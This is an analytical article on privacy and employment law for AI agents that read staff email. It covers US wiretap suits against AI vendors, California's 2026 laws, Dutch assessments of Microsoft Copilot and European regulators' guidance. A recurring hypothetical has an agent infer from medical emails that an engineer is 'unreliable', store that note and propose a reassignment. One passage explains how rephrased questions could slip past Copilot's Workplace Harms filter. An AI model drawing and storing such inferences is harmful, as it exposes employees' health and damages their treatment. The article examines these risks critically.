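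| Delaware (2001) | A notice on each day the employee uses company email or internet, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |
| New York (2022) | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted notice | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |

New York's statute supplies the wording of the notice, which must tell staff that their email may be subject to monitoring "at any and all times and by any lawful means". A firm that copied this sentence into its contracts in 2022 and connected an agent in 2026 would very likely comply without notifying existing staff again. Employees in Connecticut have a better argument that an old notice does not cover the agent. Connecticut requires employers to name the *types* of monitoring, and an agent that interprets the content of everyone's mail is arguably a different type from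 a log of who wrote to whom.

Delaware and New York exempt processes that manage the type or volume of mail, don't target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter fits this exemption, but an agent that answers a manager's questions about a project does not.

None of the three statutes requires an employer to explain that software will draw conclusions about people, store those conclusions or act on them. An employee who reads the word "monitoring" in a notice will probably imagine a manager looking through messages after a complaint. The engineer would not learn from the notice that a message to a colleague could lead to a proposal to reassign work. The notice may be enough to avoid a fine, but it leaves employees poorly informed.

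A fuller notice can still benefit the employer. If the policy describes the agent, an employee who later sues will find it harder to argue, as in *Watkins*, that they had agreed only to narrower monitoring.

### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

An agent usually gives an outside vendor access to the messages, because the vendor's model processes them. American plaintiffs have begun to sue such vendors for eavesdropping.

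An early case concerned Google's use of software to scan Gmail messages so it could target advertising and build profiles of users. Google argued that the scanning fell under wiretap law's exception for the ordinary course of business. In September 2013, Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case. She read the exception as covering only interceptions that help the provider deliver its mail service, although another judge in the same court read it more broadly that December. The fact that software did the reading did not protect Google, and the same argument has had little more success in Europe. Koh also rejected the argument that people without Gmail accounts had agreed to the scanning by writing to people who had them. In 2014, however, she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because users had learned about the scanning in different ways and some might have consented.

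Most of the recent cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretap law from 1967. Section 631 makes it unlawful to read a message in transit without the consent of all parties. A party to the conversation cannot breach this rule by listening, so a vendor will argue that it is only a tool of its customer, who is a party.

Judges now have to decide whether an AI vendor is more like a tape recorder used by someone on a call or a third person listening in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California discussed an older case of each kind in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A man who taped his own telephone call had not broken the law, but a woman's friend who secretly listened to her call with her ex-husband could have. In the friend's case, California's Supreme Court objected to an unannounced second listener, "whether that auditor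 be a person or mechanical device".

Courts have developed two main tests for whether a vendor is a third party. Under the *extension test*, a vendor is a tool unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the *capability test*, it is a third party if it is able to use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the capability test to software that transcribes customer service calls and suggests replies. Its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* had dismissed the first complaint but allowed the plaintiff to amend it, and in February 2025 the judge let the amended complaint proceed. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), Google's terms let it use call data for its own purposes if the business client gave permission,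 and the judge found this enough to suggest capability. Google also argued that its software had done the listening and was not a "person". She replied that Google is legally a person and acted through its technology.

Six months later, the same court used the capability test against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. A customer who called a Domino's in Delano, California, gave her name, address and card number without knowing that another company was handling the call. ConverseNow's website advertised that its system learned from millions of live conversations each month.

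The main argument for the capability test is that another clause of section 631 already punishes the *use* of intercepted information, and that clause would add little if the ban on reading also required use. The test's weakness is that almost any cloud company is technically able to exploit what passes through its servers. Judges have partly dealt with this by looking at what a vendor's terms allow. In a case against Salesforce, a judge found the first complaint inadequate because it did not show that the company could use chats for anything other than passing them to its client. The plaintiffs then added details about how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats, and the claim survived.

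An employer choosing an agent should therefore read the vendor's terms. Microsoft's statement that it does not train its underlying models on Copilot prompts or retrieved data would help under either test. A contract that lets the employer permit training later is riskier, because Google's terms in *Ambriz* were similar.

These rulings concern whether a case may continue, so the judges assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. One district judge's ruling also doesn't bind another. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that no clear rule has emerged and that both sides have won rulings.

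### Note-takers and the Otter.ai case

Most agents that search old mail read it after delivery, which gives employers and vendors a good defence under laws that cover only messages intercepted in transit. That defence isn't available for meeting assistants, because they transcribe people as they speak. Once the transcript is on the employer's system, an agent can search it along with the email.

In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, Justin Brewer claimed that Otter's note-taker had intercepted his conversations for the company's financial benefit. Other plaintiffs brought similar cases, which the federal court in San Jose combined. Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host.

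In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the core privacy claims against Otter to proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models, so they could argue that it was an eavesdropper. Claims under the federal Wiretap Act, CIPA and Illinois's biometric privacy law all survived, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) notes that several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings. Shortly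 before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* said that no court had decided any of the note-taker cases on the merits.

Granola, a rival to Otter, may be harder to defend. Otter can join a meeting as a visible participant, whereas Granola records from the user's own microphone and speakers, so the other people in the meeting see nothing. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola* emphasizes that the company markets this design as an advantage. Granola offers ways to notify the others, but the customer has to turn them on.

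*Thele v. Google* concerns a product closer to an email agent, Google's AI model Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs said Google had switched Gemini on by default. In July 2026 the court dismissed their complaint because they had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a case. As Wen explains, they described what Gemini could have read but identified no personal data that it had accessed or used. They couldn't get an injunction either, since they could remove the risk by disabling the feature. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that they had filed a new complaint.

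The engineer in the firm of 400 would have a stronger position on both points. The activity log shows that the agent retrieved the message about medical treatment, and the note and the proposed reassignment show how the agent used it. The engineer also has no setting to keep the agent out of the firm's mailboxes.

### Correspondents who never saw the policy

An employer can ask its employees to sign a policy consenting to monitoring, but it can't ask everyone who writes to them. This is seldom a problem under federal law, because one party's consent is enough. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some kinds of communication.

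Suppose a supplier in Sacramento writes to the engineer, "Hope the treatment is going well. When do you need the parts?" The engineer has accepted the firm's policy, but the supplier has never seen it and may not know the firm uses an agent. If software passes the message to an outside vendor as it arrives, the supplier could sue under section 631.

The firm could answer that the supplier wrote to the *company*, which makes the company a party to the message and the vendor its tool. This argument works well for the question about parts but less well for the remark about the treatment. The firm could also argue that the agent read only delivered mail. That is probably its best defence, but it doesn't apply to meetings and is weaker for an agent that handles new mail immediately.

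A company would not necessarily avoid California's law by moving its mail server out of the state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied that law to a brokerage whose Atlanta office had recorded calls with Californian clients, even though Georgia required only one party's consent. The court did not allow damages for the earlier recordings because the brokerage might reasonably have relied on Georgia's law, but companies have had clear warning since the ruling.

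CIPA allows $5,000 in damages per violation without proof of financial loss. If 2,000 Californians wrote to the firm and each proved one violation, the firm would owe $10 million. Notice statutes carry much smaller penalties. Delaware's would total $40,000 if the firm informed none of its 400 employees, counting one violation per employee.

The lack of consent may even revive the federal claim. Under the Wiretap Act, one party's consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or tort. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiff in the Granola case uses this exception to argue that the alleged breach of California law cancels the customer's consent. The argument seems strained for an ordinary employer, whose purpose is to get meeting notes, not to break California law.

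An email footer announcing that the firm monitors messages would only partly solve the problem. Outsiders would see it only after the firm had replied to them, and "monitor" may again be too vague. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a caller to a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She argues that the notice did not tell her a separate AI company would receive the conversation and use it to improve its models. A more useful footer would name the vendor and say what the agent does with incoming mail. The firm could also leave outsiders' messages out of the index until it has informed them.

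Businesses have tried to change the law. As first written, California's SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from section 631 and related provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) called this too blunt, because it might also shield genuine intrusions. The bill that reached the governor was much narrower. According to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026), it restricts claims over devices that record metadata but leaves the all-party consent rules unchanged.

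Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 690. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that he asked the legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA, which they take to mean the wiretapping provision. Some judges would welcome that, and CalMatters (2026) quotes federal judge Vince Chhabria calling the law a "total mess" when applied to modern web technology. Still, the legislature has just refused to grant an exemption, so an employer would be unwise to design an agent that depends on one.

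### California's privacy agency

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute, has fully covered employees since 2023. It applies to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, which a firm of 400 people could easily exceed. The act treats the contents of a person's email as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. The firm would hardly be the intended recipient of a private message between two colleagues about a hospital visit, though it plainly is for an order for parts.

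The engineer can already use the law to find the note, because employees may ask what personal information a business holds about them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences the business has drawn itself, and "unreliable" is such an inference. Employees who get no answer can complain to the privacy agency, but CalMatters notes that the law doesn't let individuals sue over routine tracking.

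According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 947, the statute also calls for regulations on automated decisions, including rights to opt out and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and two parts of them matter for agents.

Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with California's new rules for that technology from 1 January 2027. These decisions include hiring, promotion, dismissal, pay and the assignment of work. A business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it produced a result, and let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when they can appeal to a human reviewer.

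These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The firm of 400 falls outside the rules if its manager understands the agent's proposal, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to reject it, but not if the manager approves such proposals without looking into them. The firm would be wise to record what the manager checked, since an approval looks the same in a log whether or not the manager reviewed the proposal.

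The rules on risk assessments are broader. A business must carry one out before it uses automated processing to infer, for example, an employee's performance, health or reliability from systematic observation at work, even if a person reviews the result. If the processing began before 2026, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

The agent's note about the engineer is a fairly clear example of such an inference. The firm continuously and automatically indexes every message the engineer sends or receives, so it would have a weak argument that answering one question about a project is not systematic observation. The assessment resembles a European DPIA, though the firm does not have to show it to its staff or consult their representatives.

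### SB 947 and the other laws of 2026

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises. SB 947 covers automated discipline and dismissal. SB 951 requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

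AB 1883 could affect an employer whose managers ask an agent which team members seem unhappy. New California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date, according to the law firm Wiley in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as one whose "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. Spam filters and databases are exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) was written with typical predictive systems in mind. An agent that writes a page of prose about a delayed project might not fit the definition, but calling an engineer unreliable is a classification,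 and proposing a reassignment is a recommendation.

An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. When announcing the decision, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system. The employee may then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

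The corroboration rule lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the result, so a manager could satisfy it by rereading the five messages and agreeing with the agent. The 55 messages the agent retrieved but did not use might show that a supplier caused the delay. A careful reviewer would also look at the engineer's work and talk to the engineer, but the law mentions work product and interviews only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

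The larger difficulty for the engineer is that a reassignment may not count as discipline. If it doesn't, SB 947 requires no corroboration or notice from the firm, even if the engineer loses the most interesting part of the job. The privacy agency's rules, which SB 947 expressly keeps in force, do cover the assignment of work.

Some of SB 947's prohibitions apply even when no one is disciplined. Employers may not use a system to infer characteristics protected by the state's discrimination law, which include disability and certain medical conditions. If the agent concluded from "hospital" and "every Tuesday" that the engineer had a chronic illness, the firm might breach this rule. The firm would argue that it had used the agent to explain a delay and that the inference was accidental, but the law does not specify whether that is a defence. Employers also may not use a system to predict that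 workers will exercise their legal rights and take action against them for it, which would cover a search for likely union organisers.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Good activity logs would help an employer that followed the rules prove it. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

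The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) calls the bill the first law of its kind in the country. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. The cost objection would have been stronger against its predecessor, SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025 as unfocused and overly broad. Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update* explains that SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers when they deployed or used an automated decision system.

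SB 947 drops that duty and requires notice only afterwards, so an employee whom the agent has assessed many times without any disciplinary result may never learn of the assessments under this law. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Her statement overlooks the notice statutes and the privacy agency's regulations, but it fairly describes the engineer's position in most states, where the firm could search the mail, store the note and reassign the work without telling anyone that an agent was involved.

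## Microsoft 365 Copilot under review by Dutch assessors and works councils

When an employer buys an AI agent, the vendor controls part of what happens to staff email. Microsoft's decisions affect an unusually large number of people. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, says customers add 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages to Microsoft 365 every week. Dutch public bodies and Microsoft's own works councils have examined its assistant, Copilot, and the company changed the product in response. Microsoft has since begun selling agents that need much less human direction than the Copilot they examined.

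### Four high risks in the Netherlands

Two Dutch organisations negotiate with Microsoft on behalf of the public sector. SLM Rijk, a team at the justice ministry, deals with large software suppliers for central government, and SURF is the IT cooperative of the country's universities and research institutes. Both announced the results of a DPIA of Copilot in December 2024.

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reported four high risks, attributed them mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processed personal data, and concluded that public bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully. Small pilots could continue if the organisation supervised them properly and avoided uses aimed at processing personal data. A manager might have thought that a question about a late project met the second condition because it doesn't mention a person. SURF's report also described seven groups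 of smaller risks, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, responded with a list of commitments to meet by 4 April 2025, and Microsoft later announced that it had met them early. The consultancy Privacy Company then assessed Copilot again for SURF. Its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks. Of the four earlier high risks, two were now rated medium and two low.

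PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes much of the evidence in the updated 217-page report. The testers intercepted the traffic between Copilot and Microsoft's servers. They also asked Microsoft for the personal data it held about the use of Copilot, as any user may under the GDPR.

| High risk in December 2024 | Evidence | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
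|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answers to people who ask for their data | Some fields in the diagnostic data came back empty | Explained that it collects nothing for those fields | Low |
| Too little information about the data Microsoft says it needs to run Copilot | Testers found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports on how the software runs | Published fuller documentation | Low |
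| Inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers | Copilot invented academic papers and attributed work to the wrong people | Promised changes to the interface that prompt users to check answers | Medium |
| Long storage of diagnostic data | Microsoft keeps the data for up to 18 months | Said that it may need the data for the whole period | Medium |

In one accuracy test, Copilot had access to ten articles in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Asked about international data transfers, it suggested five recent papers with different titles, but all five citations linked to the same article. A reader can catch that mistake by following the links. A mistaken sentence about a colleague's work, drawn from several emails, would take longer to catch.

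The diagnostic data contain codes instead of names, but SURF thought they were detailed enough to re-identify people. Customers can shorten the 18-month retention period by deleting a user's account, but this doesn't help current employees.

The latest reassessment came in May 2026. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reports that SLM Rijk and SURF left their recommendation unchanged, so public bodies can continue to use Copilot responsibly. Kimmijser leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, and the article naturally stresses the improvements, but it also confirms that the two medium risks, accuracy and storage, remained eight months later.

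On accuracy, Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them, so they should review its output. This works reasonably well when users ask about their own work. In the firm of 400, though, the manager would be reviewing a claim about the engineer, who knows best whether it is true but would never see it.

### What the ratings leave to the employer

An employer could easily overestimate what a low or medium rating covers. Three of the four original risks concerned Microsoft's handling of data, and the fourth concerned mistakes. None concerned managers using Copilot to find accurate but private information about staff.

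SLM Rijk left much of that problem to the organisations that use Copilot. It told them to train their staff, manage access rights carefully and put their internal data in order, and expected these measures to take more effort than the technical settings. Privacy Company added that the nine low risks were low only if universities took the recommended precautions. These included blocking Copilot's access to Bing, deciding which tasks staff may use Copilot for, and sending SURF a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data.

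IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), written for Dutch municipalities, warns that Copilot can use poorly protected SharePoint documents even when the user lacks the necessary access. This appears to contradict the permission check that Microsoft describes, but both can be right if IBD means users whose accounts can open documents they have no business reason to see.

The justice ministry's team also began assessing how Copilot affects fundamental rights other than privacy. It paused this work in 2024 because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system. The DPIA therefore barely covers whether an employee might face discrimination because Copilot revealed an illness.

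Other public employers have assessed Copilot for their own offices. The first draft by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was 169 pages long. It covered only "any new data protection impact" of switching on Copilot and Microsoft Graph, which connects Copilot to an organisation's mail and files, because the office had already assessed Microsoft 365 (ICO, 2024). In Denmark, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, 2026) is 245 pages long. Økonomistyrelsen, the state's agency for public finance and management, is the controller, and Statens It is the state's IT agency.

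The British approach saves work and makes sense for storing employee data, since the mail server holds the same messages as before. But an employer would be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed for its staff. Copilot lets a colleague search by meaning and receive a conclusion about a person, which an assessment written for ordinary email is unlikely to have covered.

The Danish agencies issued their second version on 23 February 2026, 12 weeks after the first. A firm with 400 employees is unlikely to write a 245-page assessment, but it could keep a short one and revise it just as often. It should also add details a national negotiator can't know, such as which managers may use Copilot and whether they may ask it about named employees.

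### How the works councils came to tolerate Copilot

Microsoft had to consult its European works councils before its staff in Europe could use Copilot. Its published accounts present the consultation as a success, but they also quote works council chairman Carsten Schleicher on the German council's concerns.

According to Microsoft (2024), the German council at first resisted because it feared that some answers amounted to an evaluation of individual employees, or drew conclusions about them that the data did not support. For example, someone could ask Copilot to rank the performance of everyone in a meeting. In Microsoft's *Transforming into an AI-first Frontier Firm in partnership with our works councils* (2026), Schleicher recalls that people could ask the earliest generative AI tools anything and get an answer, even about religion or ethnicity.

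The council eventually agreed to *conditional tolerance*, which let staff use Copilot under restrictions while the council continued to review it. The council could still ask Microsoft to block features. Some council members joined the first group of users and passed their criticism to the engineers. The law firm CMS recommends a similar temporary agreement for other companies.

In France, an employer normally has to give full details when it consults employee representatives, but Microsoft did not yet know how Copilot would affect work. Microsoft France therefore asked its council to nominate members for a technology committee, which met weekly to examine and test new tools. The French council approved Copilot in February 2024. The Dutch council was the last to agree to a tolerance phase, which ended in spring 2025, when Copilot had approval for Microsoft staff worldwide.

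Council members who had tested the software could judge it better than if they had only read a description. The most useful part of the arrangement, which few other works councils could copy, was that the employer's own engineers could change the product when Microsoft's council objected to an answer. The council at a firm with 400 employees can ask its employer to turn a feature off, but only if Microsoft provides a setting for that.

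### Two limits on judging staff

Copilot now has a *Workplace Harms filter*, which Kimmijser says Microsoft developed in dialogue with works councils around the world. The filter helps prevent the model from drawing conclusions about employees or evaluating them based on workplace communications. If the manager asked whether the engineer was reliable, Copilot should therefore refuse to say.

The manager could probably get around the filter without trying to, by asking which tasks the engineer finished late and then judging the engineer from those facts. The filter might also let through a sentence such as "testing stopped for two weeks while the engineer was in hospital", which contains no judgement but reveals the fact the engineer would most want to keep private.

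The filter may not protect firms that build their own agents on Microsoft's index. If another company's model generates the answers, the firm would probably have to add and test its own filter.

Microsoft offers a separate control for Teams meetings, the Copilot inference and evaluation policy. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* tested it soon after its release. The policy was off by default, and an administrator who wanted to use it had to create a group of users, turn the policy on for that group with a command, and wait up to a day for it to take effect.

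After that, Copilot declined to answer group members' questions about someone's performance, emotions or personal traits, such as whether a participant seemed happy or who had contributed most. The policy also blocked some fairly harmless questions, including whether a particular person was taking part in the meeting.

The policy restricts only questions asked by members of the group. Copilot answered the same question when a participant outside the group asked it. If an employer added only the engineer to the group, the engineer could not ask about colleagues, but the engineer's manager could still ask about the engineer. The firm would have to add all 400 employees to protect them from each other's questions, and the policy would still cover meetings but not email.

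Privacy Company had a different complaint about the Workplace Harms filter, that customers could not disable or adjust it. Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, according to PPC Land. It was unclear whether these replaced an earlier promise to document the filter in as much detail as the one for harmful content, including its definitions and severity scale.

The assessors treated this as part of the accuracy risk, because an answer can mislead by leaving something out. For example, if a personnel officer asks Copilot to summarise a bullying complaint and the filter removes the passages that criticise a manager's behaviour, the officer may think the complaint is trivial. The officer cannot know what the filter is supposed to remove.

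It is good for employees that their employer can't switch the filter off, since the employers keenest to rank their staff would be the first to do so. But an employer that relies on the filter as a safeguard must be able to explain what it does. Microsoft could answer most of the complaint by publishing the definitions and its test results, and by letting customers make the filter stricter but not weaker. Microsoft says it offers some controls over the filtering of harmful or sensitive content in Copilot Chat, though these may not include the Workplace Harms filter.

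### When a confidentiality label fails

Employers can attach sensitivity labels to messages and set rules that block Copilot from using those marked confidential. In January 2026 a fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 let Copilot summarise labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Microsoft traced the fault to a coding error. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a guide to writing these assessments, cites it as evidence that labels are a layer of protection but can fail.

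The fault did limited damage because most people had written the messages in those folders themselves, so a summary told them little they didn't already know. It would have been far more serious in an agent that searches everyone's mail, because a manager could have received a summary of someone else's confidential draft.

The fault matters mainly because a firm might justify using Copilot partly on the ground that labels keep medical and disciplinary correspondence out of Copilot's answers. If the labels stop working, the firm's legal assessment is wrong from that day, even though nobody at the firm has changed a setting. The firm could check for such failures by sending itself a labelled test message containing an invented fact and regularly asking Copilot about it.

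### Employees' prompts as evidence

Employers can search the prompts and answers in Copilot's logs for several purposes. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft announces general availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists the tools that cover prompts, answers and files in Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks. They include audit logs; eDiscovery, which lawyers and compliance staff use to find evidence; and Insider Risk Management, which looks for signs that employees may be leaking data or breaking rules.

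A prompt can reveal more than an email. An employee might ask Copilot for help with a request to work fewer hours because of depression, then decide not to send it. The prompt remains in the employer's system, even though the employee may have thought of it as a private note. Under the *Bărbulescu* factors, a warning that the company monitors email would be a weak basis for reading prompts, so employers should tell staff that prompts are stored before they start using Copilot.

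IBD found it unclear how long Microsoft keeps prompts and answers, and told municipalities to limit unnecessary storage. If employers delete everything quickly, however, works councils may lack the records they need to check whether managers have asked Copilot forbidden questions. An employer could keep the records for a fixed period but allow searches of a named employee's prompts only when there is a specific suspicion and a works council representative is present.

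Usage figures also give employers information about staff. Microsoft provides administrators with reports on how users adopt Copilot and keep using it, and lets analysts compare usage with business results. A manager could use these figures to pressure employees who rarely use Copilot. The employer in the Hamburg case had no comparable information.

### From "not proactive" to always on

The councils tested an assistant that mostly responded only when asked. In Microsoft's account of the process, Edith Dubuisson, who manages the company's relationship with the French council, said "Copilot is not proactive in what it does" and added that it would not perform tasks nobody had given it.

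Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, fits that description only loosely. Microsoft's *Application card* explains that a user can describe a multi-step task, and Cowork then searches for information, creates documents, schedules meetings and sends emails. It shows each step as it works, and the user can pause or cancel the task.

Cowork asks for approval before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, posting in Teams or changing a file. The user can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action, and that choice applies until the conversation ends. The approval step protects people from messages that Cowork might send by mistake, but it gives much less protection to the people Cowork reads about, because searching mail is not among the actions listed as needing approval.

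Users can also schedule a prompt to run automatically. A manager might set Cowork to check every Monday who is holding up the project. Even if the Workplace Harms filter blocked some of the answers, the manager would be monitoring employees regularly rather than asking once.

Microsoft says that Cowork does not keep a memory between conversations, which would prevent it from storing the note about the engineer as the invented agent did. But users can write up to 50 sets of instructions, called custom skills, with reference files attached, and Cowork looks for these skills at the start of each conversation. If a manager saved a list of "unreliable" colleagues in such a file, it would work much like agent memory. The files Cowork produces also remain in the user's online storage.

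Dubuisson's description could still just about fit Cowork, since a user has to assign or schedule each task, but it does not fit Autopilot. In *'A new OS for work'*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Microsoft would sell Autopilot as an always-on agent and bill customers by usage. Microsoft began releasing it on 17 November, first to customers in its early-access programme, Frontier. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) calls it "persistent, proactive and personal" and says it runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user turns off their laptop.

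Autopilot also affects the user's colleagues, who did not choose to use it. Because it runs all day, it can process far more of what they write than an assistant that someone consults twice a week. An employer could fairly reply that Autopilot is still a personal agent working for one person who chose to use it, but this addresses only that user's own privacy. A council that approved Copilot because it acted only on request would have good reason to ask for a new review.

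The underlying models have also changed. Microsoft uses Anthropic's Claude models in Cowork, and Spataro writes that Copilot now chooses between models automatically unless the employee picks one. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, data that Anthropic processes fall outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. The guide dates Anthropic's role as a subprocessor, a company that processes data for Microsoft, to January 2026. Employers with an older assessment should check which models their staff can use and where those models run.

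Microsoft's own works councils will usually review the platforms on which employees build agents rather than each agent. In Microsoft's 2026 account, Irina Chemerys, who oversees the process, compares this to the approval of Power BI, the company's software for making charts and reports. The councils approved Power BI once, and employees can now create reports with it. In some countries, employees who build an agent that could affect the workplace in a sensitive way must seek approval themselves.

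A council could not practically review thousands of small agents, many of which only book rooms or reformat documents. The comparison with Power BI is less convincing for agents that read mail. Someone who builds a Power BI report chooses its data in advance, whereas an agent can turn up information it wasn't built to look for. The employee who built the agent may believe that it deals only with project deadlines and see no reason to ask for approval.

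Microsoft could keep platform reviews for most agents and require a separate review for any agent that can search other people's messages, run without a new request or store information about named colleagues. Software could check for these features, so the decision would not depend on the builder's judgement. Microsoft already faces this question as an employer, since it is giving its own staff Autopilot agents, according to its *Inside Track*.

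## What the Spanish and British regulators say about agents

While Microsoft's works councils and the Dutch assessors examined one vendor's product, two data protection authorities have written about agents in general. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January 2026, and Spain's AEPD published 71 pages of guidance in February. Neither document focuses on staff email, but their reasoning is easy to apply to the 400-person firm whose agent explained why a project was late and stored a note that an engineer was unreliable.

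### An agent as a means

The AEPD separates what a controller wants to do with personal data from the means it chooses. Its main example is staff travel. An agent finds a trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels, checks transport routes and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same job with the same data, so the AEPD holds that the data protection analysis is the same in all three cases. To clear away what it calls "technological fog", it advises controllers to first imagine people carrying out each operation, then consider what the agent changes.

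The AEPD concludes from this that a firm needs no new lawful basis if its agent adds no processing to what the firm already did. Any processing the agent does add needs its own lawful basis, plus an exception if it involves health data or another special category of data.

This approach prevents critics from treating every agent as suspect, because an agent that books trains raises few problems that a clerk with access to the same diary would not also raise.

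However, the AEPD heavily qualifies the rule. It accepts that an agent can widen the scope of processing and add purposes, and it tells controllers to review an existing process before adding an agent to it. The agent might involve more outside companies, collect data about more people or build profiles. In the AEPD's view, these effects depend on how the controller sets up the agent and are not inherent in agents.

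### Is it the same processing?

Suppose a director's assistant reads the director's incoming mail, flags urgent messages and drafts replies. The director then replaces the assistant with an agent that can open only that mailbox. By the AEPD's reasoning, the firm could keep its existing lawful basis because the purpose and the messages stay the same.

But the GDPR doesn't apply to what the human assistant remembers, because it covers only automated processing and structured paper files. If the assistant reads about the engineer's treatment and privately decides that the engineer is unreliable, there is no record to search or correct. An agent that stores the same conclusion creates new personal data, and its index and log are also new. So even an agent that does the assistant's job faithfully usually adds processing, as the AEPD defines it.

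An employer could argue that these are technical by-products, like the temporary copies any mail program makes. The AEPD accepts that legitimate interests can cover extra processing for cybersecurity if it is necessary and proportionate. The employer's argument is fair for a short-lived security log, or for working notes that disappear when the task ends, but it doesn't justify a lasting judgement about a colleague.

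Company-wide search has a more basic problem. The firm of 400 never employed anyone to read everybody's mail, so no earlier processing has a lawful basis that could extend to the agent. The human equivalent would be a clerk who had read all 800,000 messages, remembered them all and answered any manager's question about a colleague. Few employers would think their existing email policy allowed this. The AEPD's comparison with people, applied to staff mail, is therefore a good argument for a new legal assessment.

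The AEPD also distinguishes a risk, which may never happen, from a "critical impact", which is certain. Its example is recording all of someone's communications, which affects that person's rights even if nothing leaks. Indexing everyone's mail seems to have the same kind of effect, so the firm would have to show that the impact is proportionate and could not discount it as unlikely.

### Purposes for open-ended tasks

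The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the main legal chapter of the January report, warns that organisations might define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent could do. A purpose such as "helping managers run projects" would cover finding the cause of a delay, but also judging the engineer and perhaps ranking the whole team.

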